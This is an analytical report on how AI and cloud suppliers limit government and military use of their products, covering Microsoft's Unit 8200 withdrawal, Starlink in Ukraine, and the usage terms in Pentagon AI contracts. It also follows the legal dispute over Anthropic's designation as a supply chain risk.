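A company that publishes its model's weights has little besides its licence to limit how a government uses them. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers with links to China's military had built an intelligence tool, ChatBIT, on one of Meta's Llama models. Meta's policy banned military use and Meta called the project unauthorised, but it could not take the model back. A US federal agency that broke such a licence would also face little legal risk. It is unsettled whether copyright protects weights, and even if it does, US law lets a copyright owner seek money from the federal government but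 not a court order to stop the use.

### How company policies moved

Technical controls are useful only while a company wants to use them, and between 2018 and 2025 the largest developers became much more willing to work with militaries. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, in which its software helped label objects in drone video, and about a dozen resigned. In response, Google decided not to renew the contract, then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, while allowing other military work. Other contractors continued to build Maven.

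In January 2024 OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy. It kept a ban on using its products to harm people or develop weapons, and said that some national security work, such as cyber defence, fitted its mission. That June Anthropic announced exceptions that let selected government agencies use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis. It kept its bans on censorship, malicious cyber operations, and designing or using weapons. In November, days after the ChatBIT report, Meta opened Llama to US defence agencies and their contractors, though its general policy still prohibited military use by others.

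Google dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments that share their values. The argument is respectable, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made it more persuasive than it was in 2018. Google also had a commercial reason to drop the pledges, since military contracts were growing and competitors were ready to take them. By July 2025, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all had agreements with the Pentagon.

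Employees also had less influence over Google than before. In April 2024 Google dismissed 28 people after sit-ins against its cloud contract with Israel, and it dismissed more in the following days, for a total of about 50 according to the organisers. A company can drop a policy it adopted under pressure from its staff once it no longer fears losing them. A limit in a signed contract is more durable because the company and the customer both have to agree to change it.

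### Microsoft and Unit 8200

The clearest case of a company enforcing its terms against a military involved stored phone calls rather than a language model. Microsoft sold Israel's defence ministry cloud storage, software and AI services such as translation. In May 2025, after employees protested, the company said two reviews had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza or that the ministry had broken its terms. Microsoft (2025) acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

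On 6 August The Guardian, working with +972 and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's counterpart to the NSA, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. According to The Daily Star's *Microsoft blocks Israeli military’s use of spy tech*, the unit's system could capture and analyse up to "a million calls an hour". Microsoft's standard terms forbade mass surveillance of civilians, so the company hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate.

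The investigators did not read or listen to any of the unit's data, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. They used the company's business records, including accounts, emails and internal documents. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that these records supported parts of The Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, he credited the newspaper's sources with information that Microsoft could not have obtained itself.

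Microsoft then disabled particular subscriptions, including some storage and AI services, but the rest of its business with the Israeli military continued. The Institute for Human Rights and Business, a think tank, describes this as perhaps the first time since the war began that a major American technology company had withdrawn any product from the Israeli army. The institute's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* also explains that the first review missed the problem partly because the best-informed people had said the least. Senior staff at the Israeli subsidiary later left.

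Microsoft could act because the data sat on its own servers and its contract did not stop it from suspending service. It was also under pressure from employees and investors. In late August, protesters occupied Smith's office, and Microsoft then dismissed four employees over that month's demonstrations. IHRB adds that the company was alarmed because the European servers exposed it to EU law. Without the leak, Microsoft would probably have continued to believe its first review.

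The withdrawal was also late. Smith announced it 50 days after the newspaper report. By then the unit had moved up to 8,000 terabytes of data out of the Dutch centre, possibly to Amazon's cloud, according to Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*. There is no evidence that the surveillance ended after Microsoft stopped taking part in it.

The method would work less well for a language model. Investigators could notice thousands of terabytes in a customer's accounts, but the text a model would read and write for the million profiles in the earlier example comes to about 22 gigabytes (at four characters per token), less than a 300,000th as much. A supplier looking only at usage totals could easily miss it.

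Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in 2026, says the company is strengthening its checks before it signs national security contracts, has a new channel for employees to report concerns anonymously, and is reviewing how it manages staff with security clearances from foreign governments. The summary does not explain what went wrong with clearances, but an employee could owe secrecy to a customer about facts that her employer needs. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* points out that nobody examined the contents of the data and that the summary does not mention the departures. The data went unexamined because Microsoft had promised privacy, and breaking that promise would have worried every other government that uses its cloud.

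### A contract that forbids suspension

Israel had apparently foreseen this kind of withdrawal. In 2021 it chose Google and Amazon for Project Nimbus, a cloud contract worth about $1.2 billion that serves ministries and the military. In October 2025 the same three news organisations reported on leaked documents about the contract's terms. According to The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, the leaked terms prohibit the companies from restricting Israel's access, even if their policies change or Israel violates their terms of service. A company that restricted access would face legal action and heavy financial penalties.

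Google disputes this account. Engadget's *Google and Amazon's Israeli cloud contracts* (2025) quotes a spokesperson as saying that a request for proposals does not reflect a final contract, and that Google's terms of service and acceptable use policy govern Nimbus. Outsiders cannot check this because the full contract is not public. Both accounts could be true, since a contract can include a supplier's usage policy and also take away the supplier's right to suspend service when the customer breaks that policy. Google would then have a rule against misuse but no practical way to enforce it, even though it runs the servers, as Microsoft did.

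Israel's reasons are easy to understand, because a government that moves its records and military systems to a foreign company's cloud would be reckless to let that company turn them off during a war. Lawfare argues that Microsoft's action showed that private companies now hold "kill switches" over state surveillance, and that this power brings new responsibilities. Other governments that studied the episode will presumably ask for terms like those reported for Nimbus. They will get such terms most easily when several suppliers are competing for a large contract, as in 2021.

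### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX had even more control over Starlink, its satellite internet service. It began sending terminals to Ukraine within days of Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and Ukrainian forces soon depended on them for communications and for controlling drones. Each terminal needs a continuous connection to SpaceX's satellites, and the company knows each terminal's location. SpaceX can therefore immediately restrict service in a particular area without reading any messages.

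In September 2022 Ukraine tried to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, with sea drones that used Starlink. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, said he had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to activate coverage there. He feared the attack would make SpaceX party to a major escalation, and he also cited American sanctions on Crimea. He later said he would have turned the service on if President Biden had ordered it. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk first stated that he had ordered engineers to turn off coverage near the coast, but Isaacson accepted Musk's correction that it had never been active.

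Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had also ordered a Starlink shutdown over parts of southern Ukraine in late September 2022, during Ukraine's counteroffensive in the Kherson region, and that troops lost contact as a result. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. It had acknowledged a different restriction in February 2023, when its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control drones, because it had never meant the service to be a weapon.

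The case gives the Pentagon its best example of why suppliers should not hold such controls. An unelected businessman made a decision that affected a battle, and he had no duty to explain it to voters in either country. His fear of escalation may have been reasonable, but the Ukrainian and American governments were better placed to judge it. Governments can also use contracts to escape this dependence. The Pentagon signed a contract for Starlink service in Ukraine in 2023, and SpaceX developed a separate military network, Starshield, which Musk said the US government would own and control.

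In February 2026 SpaceX used its control over Starlink at Ukraine's request. Russian forces had been fitting Starlink terminals to drones, so Ukraine compiled a list of approved terminals and SpaceX cut off the others in the country. SpaceX had much the same technical power as in 2022, but this time the Ukrainian government chose which terminals stayed connected.

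## What terms has the Pentagon obtained from AI companies?

A military that buys from several AI suppliers depends less on any one of them than Ukraine did on SpaceX. On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (CDAO, 2025). Each was worth up to $200 million, though the Pentagon did not promise to spend that much. The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps, such as searching files and drafting an order, without a new prompt for each. The office had already worked with the Army on a toolkit that combined several commercial models, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Having four developers under contract strengthened the Pentagon's bargaining position when it later asked for new terms, because it could manage without one of them.

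### The January memorandum

Hegseth set out those terms in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into any contract through which the department buys AI services. The strategy does not include the wording or distinguish new contracts from existing ones.

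The order comes in a paragraph that mostly attacks diversity policies and "ideological 'tuning'" of models. Hegseth gives no separate argument for the order there, but the rest of the memo provides one. He describes military AI as a race and tells officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also wants the newest models on military networks within 30 days of their public release. A supplier that had to approve each new kind of use would slow this down. Hegseth has since made a stronger argument, which is not in the memo, that the armed forces should answer to an elected president and not to a company.

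The term removes suppliers' limits but leaves the Pentagon's own policies in place, including Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. Defense One (2026) therefore goes too far in taking the order to mean that AI need only meet the legal standard that applies to force in general. The same memo could weaken those policies, however. It requires the chief AI office to bring existing guidance into line with the strategy, and creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not found in statute. It is unclear whether the board could waive part of Directive 3000.09, which has its own waiver procedure, and the answer matters to any supplier whose contract relies on Pentagon policy.

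### What OpenAI's contract forbids on weapons

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks on 27 February and published excerpts the next day. The first sentence lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, "operational requirements" and established safety and oversight protocols. The excerpts do not define these apparent limits, and the Pentagon writes its own operational requirements.

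The next sentence that OpenAI quotes bars the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only where an existing law, rule or policy calls for "human control". The law allows some uses of this kind, and the condition means that the sentence forbids only those that some other rule already forbids.

Suppose senior officials approve a drone that picks its own targets, and the Army wants an OpenAI model to direct it. Directive 3000.09 requires human judgement but not human approval of each attack, so the Pentagon could argue that no rule requires human control of this drone and the contract therefore permits the plan. OpenAI could answer that human judgement is a kind of human control. The published text defines neither term.

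For other high-stakes decisions, the contract likewise requires a human to decide only where existing authorities already require it. It also repeats the directive's requirement for rigorous testing in realistic conditions.

Repeating an existing rule in a contract has some value, because breaking the rule then also breaches the contract and gives the supplier grounds to complain or leave. Without such a term, a commander's failure to follow Directive 3000.09 is normally a matter for the commander's superiors.

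OpenAI relies more on delivering its model only through the cloud, which keeps it off "edge" devices (equipment in the field, such as drones). OpenAI argues that its technology therefore cannot power a fully autonomous weapon, which would need the model on board. But a drone with a working data link, like the Ukrainian sea drones that used Starlink, could receive targets from a model in a data centre.

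### What the March amendment added on surveillance

The February language on surveillance was weak. It required the Pentagon to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, FISA and other existing rules, and it barred "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information. Almost any official programme has some constraint, however minor, so an agency that bought location data on a million Americans and had the model profile them could have argued that it complied. The contract also barred domestic law enforcement except where the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of troops as police, or other law allowed it, so this term added no limits beyond existing law.

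On 2 March, after public criticism, OpenAI announced an amendment to its Pentagon contract under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The Pentagon understands this to cover deliberate tracking or monitoring with "commercially acquired" personal information. No statute clearly stops the Pentagon from buying and analysing such data, so the contract appears to forbid something the law allows.

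A court would probably reject the argument that the amendment bans only unlawful surveillance, which a Pentagon lawyer might base on the amendment's opening words, "Consistent with applicable laws". That reading would leave the sentence about purchased data with almost no effect, and courts prefer readings that give every sentence some effect.

The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave a larger gap. An analyst who has the model search bulk data for foreign agents may learn a lot about thousands of Americans without intending to track any of them. In *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, Warren (2026) asked Hegseth whether the Pentagon's agreements allow such "incidental, non-targeted surveillance".

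OpenAI says its deal excludes the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, but the contract language it quoted does not contain this exclusion, so outsiders cannot tell how firmly it binds the Pentagon.

### If the law changes, and who decides what is lawful

OpenAI says its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so that the Pentagon must follow the current versions even if the rules later change. A contract can adopt a particular version of a document, and that version still binds the parties after someone revises the original.

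The published excerpts only partly support OpenAI's claim. They cite Directive 3000.09 with its date, 25 January 2023, but only in the sentence about testing. The ban on directing weapons depends on what law or policy "requires", without specifying a date. If Hegseth's overdue revision dropped a requirement for human control, the contract might still require testing but ban fewer uses. The phrase "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law", which Howard and Versweyveld (2026) highlighted in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, also has no date.

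The sections of FISA that required a court order to target an American abroad lapsed in June 2026, after the parties signed, because Congress did not renew them. If OpenAI's reading of the contract is right, the Pentagon must still respect those protections when it uses OpenAI's models. If "FISA" in the contract means the statute as it stands on any given day, the contract no longer includes them. An unpublished clause may settle which reading applies.

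The excerpts do not specify who decides whether a use is lawful. In practice, Pentagon lawyers will decide first, and a dispute could reach a court only if OpenAI learned of the use and sued the government. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, "as with any contract", but it has not published a termination clause. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI could stop the service during a dispute.

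### OpenAI's July principles

On 8 July OpenAI published principles for all its national security and law enforcement work in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). The announcement also describes three restrictions in its Pentagon contract: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons systems and no high-stakes automated decisions. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes the weapons ban to the principles, but their wording is looser.

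In the principles, OpenAI refuses to support systems that select and engage targets without "appropriate levels of human authorization" and limits set by people. But it says appropriate judgement "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". A commander could choose the type of target, the area and the duration, then let the weapon find its targets, much as Directive 3000.09 allows. Uses related to targeting are "not categorically disallowed", although OpenAI promises to scrutinize systems more closely if they automate much of the process.

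OpenAI says the contract's restrictions are consistent with the principles. But the flat ban on directing autonomous weapons appears only in the company's summaries, not in the principles or the published contract language.

The principles protect more people from surveillance than the contract does, because they cover everyone within a government's jurisdiction, not just US persons and nationals. They also rule out using AI to retaliate against people for exercising their rights. However, the main ban covers "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection and analysis, so a programme with official approval and some internal rules might be allowed. The March amendment would protect Americans better against profiling with purchased data.

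The wording on automated decisions is more concrete. OpenAI will not support a system that decides on its own that a person meets the legal standard for surveillance, arrest or detention. A model could still recommend an arrest to an official, but the principles require the official's review to be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal".

These principles are company policy, so OpenAI can change them without the Pentagon's consent, and they bind the Pentagon only where a contract includes them. OpenAI plans to develop them through precedents set in individual cases. It promises to share those precedents within the company, subject to secrecy rules, but outsiders would be unable to see how it applies words such as "appropriate".

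### Google's terms

Google's contract is known only through the press. Tom's Hardware reported that Google amended an existing agreement on 27 April 2026 to put its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". According to Woo, a reporter at The Information, the news site that broke the story, Google had proposed extra language during the negotiations to limit the use of its models.

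In the resulting clause, Google and the Pentagon agree that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States. The same wording covers autonomous weapons, and expressly counts the selection of targets among their functions. The clause ends with a condition, "without appropriate human oversight and control", as quoted in eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*.

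Almost every part of this is weaker than a ban. "Not intended for" describes a purpose, and "should not" is normally weaker in a contract than "shall not", the phrase in OpenAI's amendment. The condition about human oversight may apply to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case the Pentagon could monitor a whole city as long as an official supervised the work. The reference to target selection may be broader than anything in OpenAI's weapons clause, since it covers an earlier stage of an attack, but an officer who approves the targets would probably satisfy the oversight condition.

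The contract also denies Google any right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Because this clause covers only lawful decisions, Google could in theory object to an illegal order. But it would need to know about the order and show that it was illegal, while the Pentagon's lawyers argued that it was legal. Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

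Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, dismissed the limits as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). A Google spokesperson said the company remained committed to the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. A company can still turn down military work, whatever its existing contracts allow, and Google sometimes does. In February, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, Tom's Hardware reported, citing Bloomberg.

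### The other companies on classified networks

Even less is public about the other companies' agreements. xAI agreed in February to put its Grok models on classified systems, and has since become part of SpaceX. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies, and added Oracle later that day, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The Department of War's release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, gives no terms beyond "lawful operational use".

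Fortune (2026) reported that xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted terms similar to Google's. Similar terms could have different effects because the companies do different jobs. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle run data centres that host other developers' models, and a host that accepts any lawful use does not necessarily change how those models answer. Reflection, an Nvidia-backed start-up, had not publicly released a model by the time of Warren's letter, so it had no public record of refusals or usage rules to compare with its contract.

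| Company | Basis for what is known | Permitted use | Published or reported limits | Control of filters | Power to stop the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Excerpts that the company published | All lawful purposes | No deliberate tracking of Americans, including with purchased data; weapons ban tied to existing rules; cloud only | OpenAI | OpenAI claims a right to terminate after a breach |
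| Google | Press accounts of the contract | Any lawful government purpose | System "should not" serve mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without human oversight | Google must adjust them on request | No veto over lawful decisions; termination terms unknown |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Press accounts and the Pentagon's release | Reportedly any lawful purpose | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia | Press accounts and the Pentagon's release | Reportedly any lawful purpose | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
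| Oracle, Reflection | The Pentagon's release | "Lawful operational use" | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Warren asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight agreements, including changes that either side proposed during negotiations. She also asked whether OpenAI's terms in May were the same as those it announced in February. Without the documents, Congress cannot tell whether the eight agreements set the same terms.

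### The proposed terms for civilian agencies

GSA sought similar freedom for civilian agencies. On 6 March, a week after OpenAI's deal, it issued its first draft clause, which included the broad licence and the ban on refusals. It planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts through which agencies buy commercial products. After objections, GSA postponed the clause until a later update of the schedule and extended the comment period to 3 April, according to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026).

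The draft's final paragraph let an agency and a supplier agree, in an individual order, to revise the section on licences, which included the ban on refusals. A company with enough bargaining power could therefore have negotiated the ban away, though a small supplier probably could not.

According to Crowell & Moring, the June revision, which dropped both terms, would license only the model's commercially available features. An agency that bought a model with its usual filters would seem to get the filters too. But the licence also depends on how each contract defines the work, and an agency could define it broadly.

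The revision also gives suppliers some protection if officials accuse a model of ideological bias. Before a supplier has to pay for removing its model, the government must give written notice, explain its reasons and allow time for a remedy.

Contractors welcomed the narrower licence but asked for further changes. In its August comments, *CGP GSA AI Terms and Conditions Comments* (2026), the Coalition for Government Procurement objected that the clause still departs from normal commercial practice and leaves unclear when a language model has "processed" government data. GSA could adopt the clause through formal rulemaking or, more quickly, through a deviation, which lets an agency depart from procurement rules. It does not appear to have issued a final text since comments closed on 3 August.

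GSA dropped a demand that the Pentagon kept. One likely reason is that GSA published its clause and had to hear from the whole industry, while the Pentagon negotiated privately with a few competing companies.

### Layered safeguards or a veto

OpenAI argues that its arrangement protects people better than a usage policy alone. It keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the classifiers and other controls around the model. A company that relies on a contractual ban, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, can object only after it discovers a breach. OpenAI's classifiers can block a forbidden request when it arrives, without a lawsuit or a leak.

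OpenAI also makes a democratic argument. In a letter to Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) wrote that democratic governments must be able to understand what advanced AI can do and what risks it carries. In its principles, the company adds that accountable institutions, not a small group of private actors, should decide how governments use AI. On this view, a company should enforce agreed limits, help officials oversee the technology and ask Congress for better laws. OpenAI supports legislation on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and other high-risk military uses.

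Critics reply that safeguards can only enforce the limits that the parties agreed to. The Decoder observed that "all lawful use" leaves a lot of room for interpretation, and critics quoted by Axios argued that the companies' commitments rest on language that does not legally bind the Pentagon. The critics are largely right about Google's reported clause and OpenAI's weapons clause. Their argument is weaker for the March amendment, which uses mandatory language and covers data that the Pentagon can otherwise lawfully buy.

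The hardest case for OpenAI is a lawful request that its classifiers block. If OpenAI may keep blocking it, the company in effect has the veto that Hegseth says no supplier may hold. If the Pentagon can insist on an answer, OpenAI does not have full discretion over its safety stack. It is unclear from the published excerpts which term prevails. The Pentagon may have accepted this arrangement more readily because OpenAI's contract mostly cites laws and Pentagon policies, while Anthropic asked for limits of its own. OpenAI said that it had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms, and that it did not know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal.

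## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

Anthropic had been arguing with the Pentagon over the same phrase, "all lawful uses", since autumn 2025. During talks about whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil, the platform for unclassified work, the Pentagon told the company to remove every restriction in its usage policy and accept that term. Anthropic dates this demand to September 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Hegseth's January memorandum made the term compulsory about four months later.

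The Pentagon already knew about the restrictions. While they were in force, one of its security agencies vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it for Top Secret work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign in the Pentagon's records that anyone had considered the company a supply chain risk before March 2026.

### The two restrictions

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its limits but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. From December to early March, Amodei and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language about these two bans.

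Amodei objected to autonomous warfare because Claude was unreliable. He objected to surveillance because Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and because AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Better models could remove the technical objections, but only new legislation could resolve the legal one.

In a January email, Amodei presented the limits as based on knowledge of how the models fail, and said he was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. But Anthropic also told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its founding values. Its objection is therefore partly one of principle, so the Pentagon had reason to doubt that a more reliable Claude would end the dispute. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers if it could not accept the terms.

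Michael's most serious complaint, which he made in a court declaration, was that Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a meeting on 4 December to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the restrictions. For an officer facing incoming missiles, this would mean phoning a company for permission, though Anthropic may have meant it as flexibility. Michael later described it as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations apart from the usage policy itself.

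### The raid in Venezuela

In January 2026 US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, in a raid on Caracas. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that they had used Claude in the raid, through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Axios then quoted an unnamed official who said Anthropic had asked whether the raid involved its software, and that the question had worried the Pentagon. Anthropic denied raising concerns with its partners outside routine technical discussions.

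The litigation seems to concern the same exchange, though the California court's order calls it only the "Operation Incident". Michael declared that an Anthropic executive, while talking to a software supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. The records do not show whether the executive was questioning Claude's ability to do the work or the operation's legality or morality. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use, and Amodei told the department, before it took any action against the company, that he had no objection.

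This is weak evidence that Anthropic would sabotage an operation, but better evidence of how its relationship with the Pentagon was deteriorating. A raid to seize one foreign leader does not obviously involve mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons, so a commander might wonder why Anthropic was asking about it.

### The ultimatum

By then the argument was public. Amodei had published an essay in January calling for "bright red lines" against democratic governments abusing AI, and had discussed the subject with the New York Times on 12 February. Hegseth had said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

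The two men met on 24 February. According to an undisputed account by Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He added that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses".

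Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would either designate the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act. That law dates from the Korean War and lets a president make companies accept and prioritise orders for national defence. It is untested whether the government could use it to obtain software without the supplier's usual restrictions, and Hegseth never tried to do so.

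The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated the two threats as contradictory, since one would mark Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. A country can depend on a supplier it distrusts, as much of Europe did with Russian gas, so the threats are not quite contradictory. But it would be strange to compel a company to supply software for military operations if you really expected it to sabotage them.

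Amodei refused on 26 February. He wrote that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations, and that it could not "in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

### From a social media post to a formal finding

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump used a Truth Social post to order every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. He gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He also called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful during the transition.

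A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also banned every contractor, supplier and partner of the armed forces from "any commercial activity" with the company. Taken literally, the ban would have stopped Amazon, which sells cloud services to the Pentagon, from hosting Claude even for a supermarket.

Agencies obeyed quickly. An internal message at the State Department told staff to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", and the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons paused work that used Claude. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors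 and related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars.

The written justification came afterwards, in a four-page memo that Michael finished on Monday 2 March and that contains the government's whole rationale. He argued that Anthropic had raised the risk by insisting on restrictions beyond the law, and had raised it further with its "increasingly hostile manner through the press." Hegseth signed the formal determinations the next day under two statutes, and Anthropic received the notices on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

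Anthropic and the Pentagon did not reach a deal. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days, by 1 September. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

### Two statutes with different definitions

Anthropic had to file two lawsuits because Congress assigned challenges under the two statutes to different courts. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code began in the defence act for 2011, when Congress worried that foreign suppliers could hide malicious code in military networks. Section 4713 of title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) of 2018 and gives a similar power to agencies across the government.

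| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct that creates the risk | Sabotaging a national security system, maliciously adding unwanted functions or otherwise subverting it | Sabotaging an information technology product, maliciously adding unwanted functions, extracting data or "otherwise" manipulating it |
| Findings the secretary must make | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
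| Supplier's chance to respond beforehand | None in the statute, though the Constitution may require one | Notice and 30 days to reply, unless urgent national security needs justify acting first |
| Other checks | Consultation with procurement officials, a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, an explanation to Congress | A joint recommendation by senior procurement and technology officials, with a risk assessment; notice to Congress |
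| Reach | The Pentagon's national security systems and contractors' work on them | The agency's purchases of technology, including through contractors |
| Reviewing court | A federal district court, with an appeal to the regional circuit | The D.C. Circuit, on a petition within 60 days |

*Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) describes the 60-day route to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The judges had few earlier cases to guide them, as Lawfare found only one publicly reported use of either power before 2026, in September 2025. Lawfare accepted that, from the government's point of view, Claude raised some concerns about Anthropic's reliability as a supplier, but it expected the designation to fail in court, a prediction that proved half right.

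### The ruling in California

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the Section 3252 designation with a preliminary injunction on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim.

Lin began her reading of Section 3252 with the words "adversary" and "sabotage". She reasoned that Congress was concerned with hidden attacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The government argued that a company which attacked the Pentagon in the press and questioned the use of its product might sabotage a future model. Lin saw no evidence that one would lead to the other. A software supplier does not become an adversary by asking awkward questions or holding out for particular contract terms, and if it did, the statute would put no real limit on the secretary.

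The government still made a technical argument about faults in replacement models, but that argument also applied to other suppliers. Lin added that the Pentagon could have removed Claude through ordinary procurement, with Anthropic's help.

Hegseth had also skipped steps. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the only assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the same time. Hegseth also had to explain to Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but the identical letters he sent to six committees did not discuss any.

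The ban on all commercial dealings was the easiest to decide. The government conceded that no statute allowed it, and argued that the court should therefore assume Hegseth had not meant it. Lin replied that Hegseth had issued the ban without qualification, effective immediately, and had never withdrawn it.

For its free speech claim, Anthropic first had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the penalties. As evidence, Lin pointed to Hegseth's complaints of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" and to Michael's memo, which cited the company's statements to the press as a reason for distrust. The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same measures if Anthropic had refused the terms quietly. Lin found that it could not, because the Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for two years and raised the idea of a supply chain risk only after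 the dispute became public.

At the hearing, she asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. He was reluctant to answer yes or no, which also troubled her.

Lin also found that the government had violated due process, the constitutional right to notice and a hearing before the government takes certain things away. Damage to a company's reputation does not normally trigger this right, but the right does apply when officials both stigmatise a company and remove a legal benefit, such as the chance to compete for federal work. She relied on a D.C. Circuit decision issued nine days earlier in favour of Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". At a hearing, Anthropic could have corrected the main factual error in Michael's memo by explaining that it had no access to Claude after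 delivery.

Anthropic lost some of its claims. Lin rejected its claim that the president had no authority at all to order agencies to stop using its products, and she dismissed claims against agencies that had taken no action. Under the judgment, the Pentagon can still choose other suppliers and lawfully end its dealings with Anthropic.

### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit was less receptive to Anthropic. On 8 April, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while they considered the case, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital technology during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals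 Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Katsas and Rao questioned at the May hearing whether the court could legally second-guess Hegseth.

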